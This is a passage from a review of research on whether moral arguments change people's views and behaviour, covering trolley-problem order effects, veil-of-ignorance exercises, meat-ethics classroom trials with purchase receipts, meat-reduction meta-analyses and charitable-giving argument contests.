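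People might have been repeating their earlier answer, although the slider showed no numbers that they could remember. In a second experiment, Horne and colleagues therefore had some people rate the principle only after the delay. If we randomly picked one of these people who had read the transplant case and one who had not, the one who had not read it would agree with the principle more 67 per cent of the time. Among people who had also rated the principle earlier that day, the figure was 80 per cent. The groups had only 26 to 36 members each, so the difference may be luck, but 67 per cent is the safer estimate of the counterexample's effect by itself.

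People in these experiments revised the principle when it clashed with their verdict about a case. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong 2022) wrongly cites the experiments as evidence that people sometimes change the verdict instead. Timmerman's story of Lisa and the hundreds of ponds is meant to lead Singer's readers to revise a principle in the same way.

It is less clear that people gave up a belief. Some may have agreed with "whatever means necessary" while thinking of breaking down doors or ignoring speed limits, then realized from the transplant case that the phrase also covers killing. They would then have lowered their rating because they understood the sentence better, without changing their moral views. Horne and colleagues admit this possibility but think most people probably had killing in mind from the start. Asking people beforehand what the principle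 permits would have settled the question.

### Two cases together, or one after the other

The conflict can also be between a person's verdicts on two cases. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a switch would divert it towards one bystander. In another version, the switch would save the five by dropping a person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. When people judge these cases separately, most approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of dropping the person, although both actions kill one person and save five.

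In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017) had people compare two ways of saving others from a trolley, dropping a person into its path and diverting it toward a bystander. A utilitarian approves of both, and someone who thinks one must never actively cause harm disapproves of both. Someone who judges them differently can appeal to intention, because dropping the person uses them as a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the bystander's death is a side effect of diverting it. After comparing the cases, people moved away from this distinction, some becoming more utilitarian and others more opposed to doing harm. Their judgments became more consistent, but they also disagreed more with one another, which an average rating could hide.

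People may abandon the distinction because they cannot put it into words. Barak-Corren and Bazerman cite an earlier study in which a large majority of people who judged such cases differently could not justify the difference. If Mercier and Sperber are right that an intuition can be sound but hard to explain, pressure to be consistent may sometimes make people give up a sound intuition.

The order in which people see the cases affects their judgments. In several studies, people rated diverting the trolley as worse if they had just judged a case in which someone pushes a man off the footbridge. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other people. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, and Horne and colleagues later found something similar among the public.

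Order effects are a problem for anyone who hopes that consistency leads people to better views. Someone who first refuses to push the man may decide that diverting the trolley is wrong too, but it would be just as consistent to approve of the diversion first and then approve of the push. Whoever chooses the first case can therefore influence the result without offering any reasons.

### The veil of ignorance

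The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose a society's rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who in it they will be. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) turned this idea into a short exercise in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. In the footbridge case, people imagine that they are equally likely to be any of the six people involved, so they have a five in six chance of living if someone pushes the man and a one in six chance otherwise. They say what they would selfishly want, then judge the ordinary version of the case. A control group sees only the ordinary version.

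In seven experiments with 6,261 people, those who had done the exercise made more utilitarian choices. The cases included the footbridge, a medical dilemma, self-driving cars and a real donation. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) explains that people in the donation experiment could give $200 to an American charity that would cure one person of blindness or to an Indian charity that would cure two. In the exercise, they imagined having a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians, which made them more likely to choose the Indian charity.

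Here people moved towards the utilitarian verdict, whereas in the transplant experiment they moved away from it. The exercise comes close to being an argument, because it suggests that a fair choice is one you would make without knowing who you are. To check whether the arithmetic alone could explain the results, Huang and colleagues also asked 735 people about a self-driving car that could swerve and kill its passenger or drive on and kill nine pedestrians. One group imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger, as impartiality requires, and the other imagined a nine in ten chance. The one in ten odds led to more utilitarian judgments.

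That gap could partly reflect a fall in utilitarian answers in the comparison group. For someone with a nine in ten chance of being the passenger, the selfish choice is to drive on, and people may have carried that answer over to the moral question. However, Huang and colleagues report that anchoring on an earlier answer cannot explain their results as a whole.

The effect is probably modest. In 2020, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators, researchers asked 1,256 people whether a doctor could give the last one to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Of those who had done the veil exercise, 61 per cent said yes, compared with 53 per cent of the others. If the exercise pushed nobody the other way, it changed the minds of about one in six people who would otherwise have objected. But this was an easier test than the footbridge, because most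 people accepted the conclusion without the exercise, so it was not counterintuitive.

The same reasoning applies to the transplant case. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six patients is five times as likely to live if the surgeon kills one to save the other five, yet hardly anyone thinks the surgeon should do it. A person who reasons this way and still rejects the killing has some reason to doubt that selfish choices behind a veil of ignorance show what is right.

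Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance doesn't always lead people to favour the greatest total benefit. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, people belonged to groups that harvested from fields of unequal quality, and they chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off members or maximise the overall benefit. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, those who chose without knowing their own field more often told the assistant to help the worst-off. The researchers later moved people to new positions. Among those who now had a selfish reason to switch principles, people who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice in three studies, but not in a fourth. So the veil seems to make people more impartial, and they become more utilitarian when the exercise spells out equal odds of living and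 dying. Bruno (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, found that the veil's effect on judgments about self-driving cars seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information.

### Reasons after a first decision

The counterexample experiments and the veil experiments compared separate groups and did not ask people for the same judgment before and after the exercise. They therefore show how an exercise affects the judgment people form next. Getting people to take back a judgment they have already given is harder.

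*Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reading reasons changes people's decisions in moral dilemmas. Participants chose between two options, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. They were more likely to switch after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones, but few switched in any group, and people generally ended up more confident in their first decision.

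Keeping a decision after reading both sides can be sensible if the reasons are familiar and roughly balanced. The extra confidence is harder to defend in people who had read only reasons against their choice, unless they found those reasons surprisingly weak.

Horne and colleagues would explain the contrast with their own results by arguing that people find ways to dismiss outside evidence but cannot so easily dismiss a conflict between two of their own beliefs. A simpler explanation is that people defend a choice once they have made it. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the veil exercise to people who had already refused to push the man. If Horne and colleagues are right, the conflict between their own judgments should still lead these people to change their minds, whereas people who are simply defending a choice should keep refusing.

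### How much of the change is noise

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured how often people change their verdicts when nobody tries to persuade them. They asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas on a seven-point scale, and then to judge them again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66. Forty-nine per cent of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, which reversed the person's verdict on whether the agent should act. More than half of the participants reversed their verdict on at least one dilemma.

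Rehren (2020) found that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two standard questionnaires about morality. Some dilemmas produced more stable judgments than others. For the transplant case, 8 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint, compared with 20 per cent for the least stable dilemma.

Regression to the mean is therefore a serious risk in studies without a control group. With a correlation of 0.66, people who start 1.5 standard deviations below the average should rise by about half a standard deviation within a week, even if no one argues with them. Random changes affect both groups alike, so they cannot explain the average differences that Horne, Huang and their colleagues found. Order effects aren't random, since they push people in a predictable direction.

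Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited people back for a third round, which offers some evidence on whether the changes were reasoned changes of mind. The analysis included 241 of them, and only 16 per cent said they had changed their minds about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People who scored higher on a scale of open-minded thinking did not change their ratings more often.

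The researchers also conclude that the changes generally did not last, but the evidence for this is less clear. People who had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it between the next two. Since 12 per cent of all ratings crossed it the second time, roughly a third of the people who had switched sides switched back. Some of the others may have changed their minds permanently, though few attributed this to thinking or talking about the case.

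### Prompts to reflect

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind, but the answer is five. In the first experiment in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, the 2012 article that also compared strong and weak arguments about incest, Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave some people the test before three sacrificial dilemmas and others the dilemmas first. As Greene's theory predicts, people who took the test first gave more utilitarian answers to the dilemmas, and so did people who showed more reflection on the test.

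The result has not held up well. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* describes a successful replication by Paxton and colleagues in 2014, which used a dilemma based on *Sophie's Choice*, and failed replications by Attie and Knobe in 2017 and by Fereday in 2019. The averages below show how acceptable people found the utilitarian option. The sample sizes are derived from the reported statistics.

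| Study | People compared | Reflection test first | Dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues, 2014 | 17 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Attie and Knobe, 2017 | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday, 2019 | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 |

The successful result comes from only 17 people and shows an implausibly large difference of about one standard deviation. In the largest study, taking the test first raised ratings by only about 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and an effect above roughly 0.36 is unlikely given the data. Fereday also rewrote the test questions and added a fourth, so that failure would count for less on its own. But the failure in the replication atlas's entry for *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* came from a further attempt, which was meant to rescue the result. The test probably has a very small effect on moral verdicts, or none.

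A correlation between doing well on such tests and making utilitarian judgments would not show that reflection overrides intuition either. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, found that questions with no obvious wrong answer to resist could predict utilitarian judgment just as well. People who are good at these problems, or willing to work at them, may just be more inclined to count lives.

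Asking people directly for their reasons seems to have the opposite effect. In January 2025, PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reported experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, a person may refuse to kill because they respect the norm against killing, are indifferent to the number of lives at stake, or are generally reluctant to act. Gawronski's method separates these motives by varying whether a norm forbids or demands the action and whether the benefits of acting outweigh the harms. People who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

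The researchers did not control which reasons people thought of, so the result might depend on the kind of reason that came to mind. That would fit Barak-Corren and Bazerman's claim that people who have to defend a verdict readily cite the rule against causing harm. "You mustn't kill" is easy to think of and say, and it supports the verdict most people already hold about the footbridge and transplant cases.

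Reflection by itself therefore does not appear to favour counterintuitive verdicts, at least in sacrificial dilemmas. The veil of ignorance was the exercise that moved people towards them most reliably. It gives people something specific to think about, an equal chance of being anyone affected, and those odds clearly favour one answer. Asking people to think harder probably does little to make them accept an unwelcome conclusion, and asking for their reasons may strengthen their objections.

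## Field experiments on arguments against eating meat

The studies so far have nearly always measured people's answers on a scale. But people can agree that an act is wrong and go on doing it, so a few researchers have tried to record what people do after they hear a moral argument. Eating meat is a good subject for this because students buy food every day, campus tills record what they buy, and teachers report that a class on the subject sometimes leaves students considering becoming vegetarian.

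The argument most of these students met comes from the philosopher James Rachels, who set it out in a ten-page introductory article, "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" (2004). Step by step, it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to cause suffering without a good enough reason.
2. Modern meat production causes animals a great deal of suffering.
3. People's enjoyment of the taste of meat is not a good enough reason for that much suffering.
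4. So it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat.

Hardly anyone would deny step 1, but a reader can still resist the argument. Someone who thinks that people need meat to stay healthy will deny that taste is the only reason to eat it. The argument also moves from what farms do to what diners do, so it needs the further premise that people share responsibility for suffering they pay others to cause. A student who says that one chicken sandwich makes no difference to any chicken is disputing that premise.

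Most students find it counterintuitive that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical. At the University of California, Riverside, only 29 per cent of students who had just studied a different topic agreed that it is unethical. Philosophers who write about the subject mostly agree that the typical North American should eat less of this meat, and disagree mainly about whether doing so is a duty or merely good.

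### Receipts from four philosophy classes

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer disagreed about the likely result of their experiment at Riverside. Cokelet and Singer had taught the ethics of eating meat and expected students to buy substantially less meat afterwards. Schwitzgebel, who had studied how professional ethicists behave, expected no detectable change in what students bought.

In 2017 the researchers recruited four large introductory courses with 1,332 students. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read Rachels' article and received a link to an optional eleven-minute film that advocates vegetarianism and includes footage from factory farms. They then spent 50 minutes discussing the argument with a teaching assistant, who presented both sides. The charity groups had an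 article by Singer, an optional film about hunger and a discussion of the same length. The researchers excluded 189 students, nearly all because they had missed the class.

About a third of Riverside students pay for food on campus with their student cards. The researchers obtained 13,642 of these purchases, made by 495 of the students before and after the class. The students did not know that anyone would examine their receipts, so they had little reason to change their orders to please the researchers. The main analysis covered only purchases of at least $4.99, because small snacks and drinks rarely contain meat even when meat eaters buy them. The researchers chose this cut-off before they analysed the data.

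Before the class, 51.6 per cent of these larger purchases contained meat in both the meat groups and the charity groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45.3 per cent in the meat groups and rose to 51.9 per cent in the charity groups. Relative to the charity groups, the meat groups' share therefore fell by 6.6 points, or about one meat purchase in eight. When purchases of every size are counted, the relative fall is 4.1 points.

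The estimate is imprecise, as the confidence intervals for the two changes imply a true difference of anywhere from about 1 to 12 points. Even that range was calculated as if each purchase were independent, although the purchases came from fewer than 500 students who shared a small number of teachers. The effect remained statistically significant, but only narrowly, when the researchers accounted for repeated purchases by the same student.

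Stated opinion changed more. In an anonymous questionnaire about a week after the class, 43 per cent of the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity groups (d = 0.35 on the full seven-point scale). If the class turned no one against this view, it persuaded about one in five of the students who would otherwise not have agreed. Some may have given the answer they thought their teachers wanted. But the charity groups, whose article condemned spending on luxuries, were no more critical of luxuries than the meat groups, so these students did not simply repeat whatever they had been assigned to read.

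The data only weakly support the explanation that the argument changed students' opinions and that their new opinions changed what they bought for lunch. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated at −0.13 with the share of a student's later purchases that contained meat, so opinion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation. A handful of lunches is a poor measure of anyone's diet, which will have weakened the correlation. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer also suggest that the argument could have changed purchases without changing opinions. A student who already thought eating meat was wrong may have made a plan to avoid it, and another may have found ham less appetising.

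Very few students became vegetarian. The researchers checked every purchase by 38 students who had bought little meat after the class, and found only two who were clearly vegetarian. One of those two had bought no meat before the class. Most of the 38 still bought meat occasionally or mainly bought expensive drinks and snacks. Meat purchases seem to have fallen because many students cut back a little, and some of them may have bought crisps and a frappuccino instead of a burger.

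A second measure of behaviour showed no effect. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and 10 per cent of those who used it chose a meal without meat, whichever topic they had studied. This is weak evidence against the effect found in the receipts, because the 373 vouchers redeemed were too few to detect an effect of that size. The change in the receipts corresponds to roughly a 30 per cent rise in the odds of a purchase without meat, which would have raised the voucher figure only from about 10 to 12 per cent.

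The receipts also cover only some campus outlets and only students who paid by card, so a student who skipped meat at lunch but ate more of it at home would count as having cut back. The data could also understate the effect, if students who gave up meat switched to places with better vegetarian food that the receipts didn't cover. Assignment to groups wasn't strictly random, particularly in the autumn, though students couldn't have known in advance which sections would discuss meat.

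### Argument with and without footage

More than half of the students in the meat groups had watched at least part of the film, so footage of suffering animals, rather than Rachels' argument, might have changed their views. Among those who had not watched it, 38 per cent still called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 27 per cent of their counterparts in the charity groups. But students had chosen whether to watch the film.

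*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) varied whether students watched the film. In autumn 2019, 730 students in three Riverside classes read Rachels' article and attended a 50-minute discussion session. About half of the groups began with the eleven-minute film. The others spent the whole session on discussion, which their teachers tried to keep fairly unemotional. Most of the teachers led both kinds of group, which made it harder for one teacher's skill to skew the comparison. The analysis of purchases also included 226 students who were not taking any of the three courses.

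At the end of each class, the teacher left the room and students could draw a doodle on a form as an anonymous pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The table shows the results, with arrows from before the class to after it.

| Outcome | Film and discussion | Discussion only | Not in the courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 35% → 51% | 37% → 56% | not asked |
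| Pledged to avoid it for 24 hours | 36% | 41% | not asked |
| Meat in all purchases | 29.6% → 20.9% | 29.8% → 25.1% | 30.7% → 30.4% |
| Meat in purchases of $4.99 or more | 51.4% → 36.7% | 50.0% → 46.8% | 52.0% → 53.0% |

The film had no additional effect on students' stated opinions or pledges. In four earlier classes that the researchers taught similarly, 57 per cent of the students who saw the film and 53 per cent of the others agreed with Rachels' conclusion, a gap that could easily be chance. These results give some reason to doubt that only shocking images can change moral opinions about meat.

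The results for purchases were different. After subtracting the one-point rise among students outside the courses, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell by 15.7 percentage points among students who saw the film and 4.2 points among those who didn't. On these figures, the film would account for most of the change in behaviour. But the receipts came from only 113 of the 730 students, about half in each condition, and a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the film's extra effect between 1 and 22 points. For all purchases, the extra effect is only 4 points and could well be zero. Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that students can change what they buy without seeing the film, because meat's share of all purchases fell significantly in the discussion-only groups. But that fall was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the fall for larger purchases in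 those groups could easily be chance.

If the film really did change what students ate for lunch but not their opinions, Haidt's model offers an explanation. Discussion might have given students a view they could defend without changing their appetite for meat, while the footage might have reduced that appetite. This is a reasonable guess for now, but the difference between the film's effects on lunches and opinions may not exist.

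Students who accepted the conclusion still often bought meat. After the class, meat was in 35 per cent of the larger purchases by students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 50 per cent for those who didn't. The figure was only slightly lower, at 32 per cent, for students who had said they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month.

In the first experiment, all the assistants who taught the ethics of meat were vegetarian, knew the hypotheses and had volunteered for the topic, so they might have signalled what they wanted. In the follow-up, most were not vegetarian. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases among students with vegetarian teachers, and from 28 to 23 per cent among students with teachers who ate meat. Students moved towards Rachels' conclusion even when their teachers openly said that they ate meat.

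The teacher's example seemed to affect whether students pledged. Across all seven classes, 39 per cent of students pledged when their teacher was openly vegetarian, compared with 22 per cent when the teacher was openly not. Teachers chose whether to mention their diet, so other differences between them could explain some of this gap. Classmates probably mattered as well. In the main experiment, the share who pledged ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across discussion groups, and one teacher described a student standing up to announce a pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. Both patterns fit Haidt's "social persuasion" link, through which people can influence each other without arguments.

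Even without the film, students in the discussion-only groups read facts about farms that many of them may not have known, and heard what their classmates thought, so these groups did not test the effect of reasons alone. To isolate that effect, the researchers would also have needed groups that got a weak argument or a recommendation without reasons.

### How long the reduction lasts

In the first Riverside experiment, the effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks, but the data ended soon after the later classes. The researchers had hoped to follow the 2019 students for a year or more, but the pandemic prevented this.

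Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante had more success in an experiment at Occidental College in Los Angeles, published in 2020. They randomly assigned ten economics classes to a talk about meat or a talk about economic inequality, and tracked 49,289 lunches and dinners over the academic year. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent after the talk about meat, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, a briefing on the same experiment, reports that the effect was stronger in the first semester but remained statistically significant through the full academic year. Both accounts could be right, because an effect averaged over a whole year can be significant even if it is weak by the end.

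The later follow-up makes it look less likely that the effect faded. *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) covers about 103,000 meals bought by 213 of the students. Compared with the control group, students who had heard the talk became 4.6 percentage points less likely to choose meat in the first year, 6.4 points in the second and 9.7 points in the third, with an average of 5.6 points over the whole period. They chose more vegetarian meals and fewer with chicken or fish, so they were not just swapping beef for chicken.

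The effect seemed to grow mainly because the students who graduated and left the sample had responded less to the talk. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the reductions were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points, which is close to a constant effect. Three years is a long time for a single class to affect what people eat. But with only ten classes to assign, chance differences between classes are a real worry, and the students who heard the talk were already eating less meat before it (59 per cent of meals, compared with 66 per cent in the control group).

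The talk also differed from Rachels' argument. It spent about 25 minutes on climate change and 20 on health, and ended by urging students to eat less meat. Jalil and colleagues included the part on health because many people wrongly believe that a healthy diet must contain meat, an objection a reader might raise to Rachels' third step. But someone who gives up burgers to avoid heart disease has not accepted a moral conclusion. The experiment shows that information and encouragement can have lasting effects on diet, but not whether the effects of a moral argument about animals would last as long.

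In a French trial reported in *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, university students pledged to cut down on meat for a month, and during that month they reduced their consumption by more than students on a waiting list did. Three months later, both groups were eating less meat than at the start, by the same amount. Without the waiting-list group for comparison, the pledge would have seemed to have a lasting effect.

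### Pooling the trials

The classroom results look encouraging compared with the wider literature. A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, can show how typical they are.

In *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) pooled 100 studies and found that a favourable outcome, such as eating less meat or intending to, was on average 1.22 times as likely after an appeal as without one. Most of the outcomes were short-term and self-reported, and many were only intentions. People who have just read about suffering pigs can say they plan to eat less pork without changing what they eat.

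Four years later Maya Mathur, who led that analysis, co-wrote a much stricter one, *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025). It included only randomised trials that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention began. Each trial also needed at least 25 people in each group or, if researchers had assigned whole clusters such as school classes, at least ten clusters. The analysis covered 35 papers, with 112 interventions and about 87,000 participants.

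The pooled effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.12. If consumption followed a bell curve, a random person who received one of these interventions would eat less meat than a random person who did not about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the interventions had no effect. The effect was 0.03 for appeals to animal welfare, 0.09 for environmental appeals and 0.08 for health appeals. These differences are too small and uncertain to rank the arguments.

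When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that narrowly missed their standards, the pooled effect nearly tripled to 0.20. Some of these studies had not properly randomised people into groups, some had very small samples, and some had recorded only the meal immediately after the intervention, though people might have eaten more meat later to compensate. Correcting the strict set for publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results and shelve the rest, lowered its estimate to 0.01. According to one reply in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a discussion of the paper that includes replies from the research team, 95 of the 112 results were not individually statistically significant, but many of the studies were too small to detect an effect of this size, so some of the 95 interventions may have worked slightly.

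Two reviewers for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, found faults in the analysis. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objects that it excluded small studies, handled missing data poorly and guessed too much about effect sizes. For example, when a paper reported no effect without giving numbers, Green and colleagues entered 0.01. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (2025) praises the statistics but criticises the search for studies, which relied heavily on earlier reviews and did not use the standard databases. These faults could have shifted the average somewhat, but they would have to be very serious to hide a large effect. Adding the small studies back would probably bring in results that larger trials fail to repeat.

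For *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025) showed people in Edinburgh a 40-minute film about either farming's environmental damage or renewable energy, then gave them a café voucher. Sixteen of the 22 who saw the farming film chose a meal without meat, compared with five of the other 17. At Cambridge, 16 of 82 students chose a vegan dinner after a film about the environment or the ethics of farming, while none of the 20 in the control group did. Students who were already vegan or vegetarian could explain the difference at Cambridge, because Hankins and colleagues assigned the films to whole colleges and did not ask about diets beforehand. The share of students choosing a vegan dinner after the ethics film did not differ significantly from the share in the control group. The charity that made the farming films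 also paid for the research, though it had no part in the analysis.

The Riverside experiments are not among the 35 papers, probably because neither strictly randomized which students heard about meat. The 6.6-point difference in the first experiment is about 0.13 standard deviations when each purchase is counted separately. That is larger than the pooled effect, but the scales differ because most trials compare people rather than purchases. Green and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of true effects exceed 0.1, so a result like this would be good but not extraordinary.

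Riverside may have done better than the average appeal to animal welfare because its students read ten pages and then argued about them for most of an hour, while many of the appeals in the meta-analysis were leaflets and short videos. Mercier and Sperber expect good reasons to have the most effect in this kind of discussion. But no group at Riverside read the article without discussing it, so this explanation hasn't been tested there. The pooled effect of videos was only 0.01, which gives some reason to doubt that the film at Riverside changed purchases as much as the receipts suggest. Alternatively, footage may work better when a discussion follows.

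### An audience that was ready to change

The Riverside researchers chose meat partly because they thought students' opinions about it varied widely and were probably unstable. This suited a test of whether teaching can ever affect behaviour, but it limits what we can infer about harder cases. Many Californian students have already heard arguments for vegetarianism, know someone who doesn't eat meat, and can buy a decent vegetarian lunch on campus. The class may have persuaded students who were already wavering. A class on Julie and Mark would probably have less success, because few people are undecided about incest.

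Age may also affect how people respond to these arguments. In *Heterogeneous Trends of Animal Product Consumption in the US*, Meyer, Freitas-Groff and Woolley (2025) used grocery-purchase data to study the growing number of Americans who avoid meat. They attribute the growth largely to new consumers replacing old ones, and much less to existing consumers changing their habits. At Occidental, final-year students showed no response to the talk, although there were only 15 of them. If people mostly settle their views on meat when young, experiments on undergraduates will overstate how easily the same argument would persuade older adults.

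The Riverside follow-up asked students for their opinions before and after the class, so one could check how much students who had firmly rejected the conclusion changed their minds. But all of these students studied the ethics of meat, so there would be no control group to separate the effect of the class from regression to the mean. A better experiment would start with students who strongly disagree with Rachels, randomly assign some of them to a control group, and collect everyone's receipts for a year.

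## Arguments for giving to charity and the conduct of professional ethicists

The Riverside researchers had to judge an argument's effect from a few lunches per student, after a class in which the students had also talked to one another. Experiments on charitable giving are simpler. Participants read a page of text online and then decide how much of a small windfall to give away. Researchers can recruit thousands of participants, assign them strictly at random and give some of them no argument.

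The disadvantage of these experiments is that giving away part of a windfall isn't much to ask. In one of them, four in five people gave something without reading any argument. Most people reject Singer's claim that keeping the money is wrong, but the experiments mostly measure donations rather than agreement with that claim.

### The drowning child and a photograph of Aisha

In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, including Singer and Greene, offered American adults a small chance of winning $100 and asked how much of it they would give to a highly rated anti-poverty charity if they won. One group read a version of the drowning-child argument with the mild conclusion that we should give at least some of our spare money. The group also read that distant children move us less because we evolved in small groups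 that helped neighbours and distrusted outsiders, and that we don't have to act on this bias.

Like Paxton, Ungar and Greene's strong argument about incest, the explanation traces a feeling to evolution in order to discredit it. Another group saw a photograph of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom a charity had helped. Two more groups got both appeals, in different orders, and a control group went straight to the question about the gift. After the researchers excluded people who had rushed or failed attention checks, 975 participants remained.

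| What people read | Average gift out of $100 | Gave something |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 | 80.6% |
| Argument | $41.83 | 83.8% |
| Photograph | $45.51 | 86.5% |
| Photograph, then argument | $43.94 | 86.7% |
| Argument, then photograph | $47.40 | 83.4% |

The argument raised the average gift by about $6, or 0.19 standard deviations, mostly because donors gave more rather than because more people gave. The evidence for an increase is borderline. Lindauer and colleagues had predicted one and used a one-tailed test, which detects a difference only in the predicted direction (p = 0.036). The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a decrease of about $0.60 to an increase of about $13. The argument and the photograph did not differ significantly, but the data are compatible with the photograph raising the average gift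 by up to $10 more than the argument did.

The argument also probably did not work by convincing people of its conclusion. After deciding on their gifts, participants rated their agreement with the statement that they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty. The average was 3.34 among those who had read the argument and 3.28 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. People who agreed more did give more (a correlation of 0.40), so the question measured something relevant to giving.

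Both appeals opened with the same paragraph about malnutrition and disease, which may itself have raised donations. No group read that paragraph alone, so the study can't rule this out. Readers could also tell what the researchers hoped for. Lindauer and colleagues reply that every charity appeal is a request, and that complying with this one could cost people real money. That is a good answer for a charity deciding what to print, but it doesn't show that reasons persuaded people, because some may have given more out of embarrassment.

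### A contest for the most effective argument

Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and May had less success with arguments they wrote themselves. Their 2022 paper, *Engaging Charitable Giving*, reports four experiments that compared arguments with a story about a child whose life improved because of donations. The story raised gifts in every experiment, by about $1 out of a possible $10, but only some of the arguments did.

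Perhaps they were bad at writing persuasive arguments. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman therefore announced a contest with a $1,000 prize, half for the author and half for a charity of the author's choice. They wanted dry philosophy, without stories, particular individuals or vivid emotional content. Schwitzgebel's *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020) describes how they tested the entries.

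The researchers chose 20 of about 100 submissions, and in April 2020 about 2,500 people each read one of them. Every participant had a one in ten chance of receiving a $10 bonus and decided beforehand how much of it to give to one of six charities. Average gifts ranged from $2.22 to $3.54, a spread that chance could nearly explain. The researchers then tested the five best arguments on new participants. About 335 people read each argument, and another 471 read part of a school science text instead.

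People who read the science text gave $2.58 on average. Those who read one of the five arguments gave between $3.32 and $3.98 on average, and each argument raised significantly more than the science text. The scores went up in the second round, even though the researchers had picked these five for their high scores and regression to the mean would normally cause such scores to fall somewhat. This is much stronger evidence than the $6 difference in the earlier experiment. Readers of the winning argument gave $1.40 more than readers of the science text, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

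Singer and Lindauer wrote the winning text, which is about trachoma, an infection that blinds people slowly. It argues as follows:

1. A donation of as little as $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma.
2. Most of us would pay $25,000 or more, if we could, to stop our own child from going blind.
3. The suffering of children in poor countries must matter more than a thousandth as much as our own child's.
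4. So it is good to support agencies that prevent blindness from trachoma.

The argument is clever because readers can accept it while still caring far more about their own children. A parent who values a stranger's child at one hundredth of their own still has to accept step 3. But the conclusion is only that giving is good, which hardly anyone denies. Singer argues in his famine essay that not giving is wrong, and the contest did not test whether people could be persuaded of that.

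Adriano Mannino's finalist came closer to a counterintuitive conclusion. He asked readers to imagine a red button that pays them $10 and exposes four children to malaria, and a green button that costs them $10 and protects four children from it. He argued that anyone who would refuse to push the red button should push the green one. This implies that keeping the money is about as bad as harming the children, and many readers would object that failing to help is different from doing harm. The text still brought in $3.84, and no difference among the five finalists was statistically detectable. Because it raised about as much money as a text with a far less demanding conclusion, it is doubtful that the size of the gift depended on how much of the conclusion readers accepted.

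Those who had read about trachoma tended to say that the text had persuaded them and led them to give more. Puzzlingly, readers of the other four arguments scored no higher on the same questions than people who had read about science, although they had given more.

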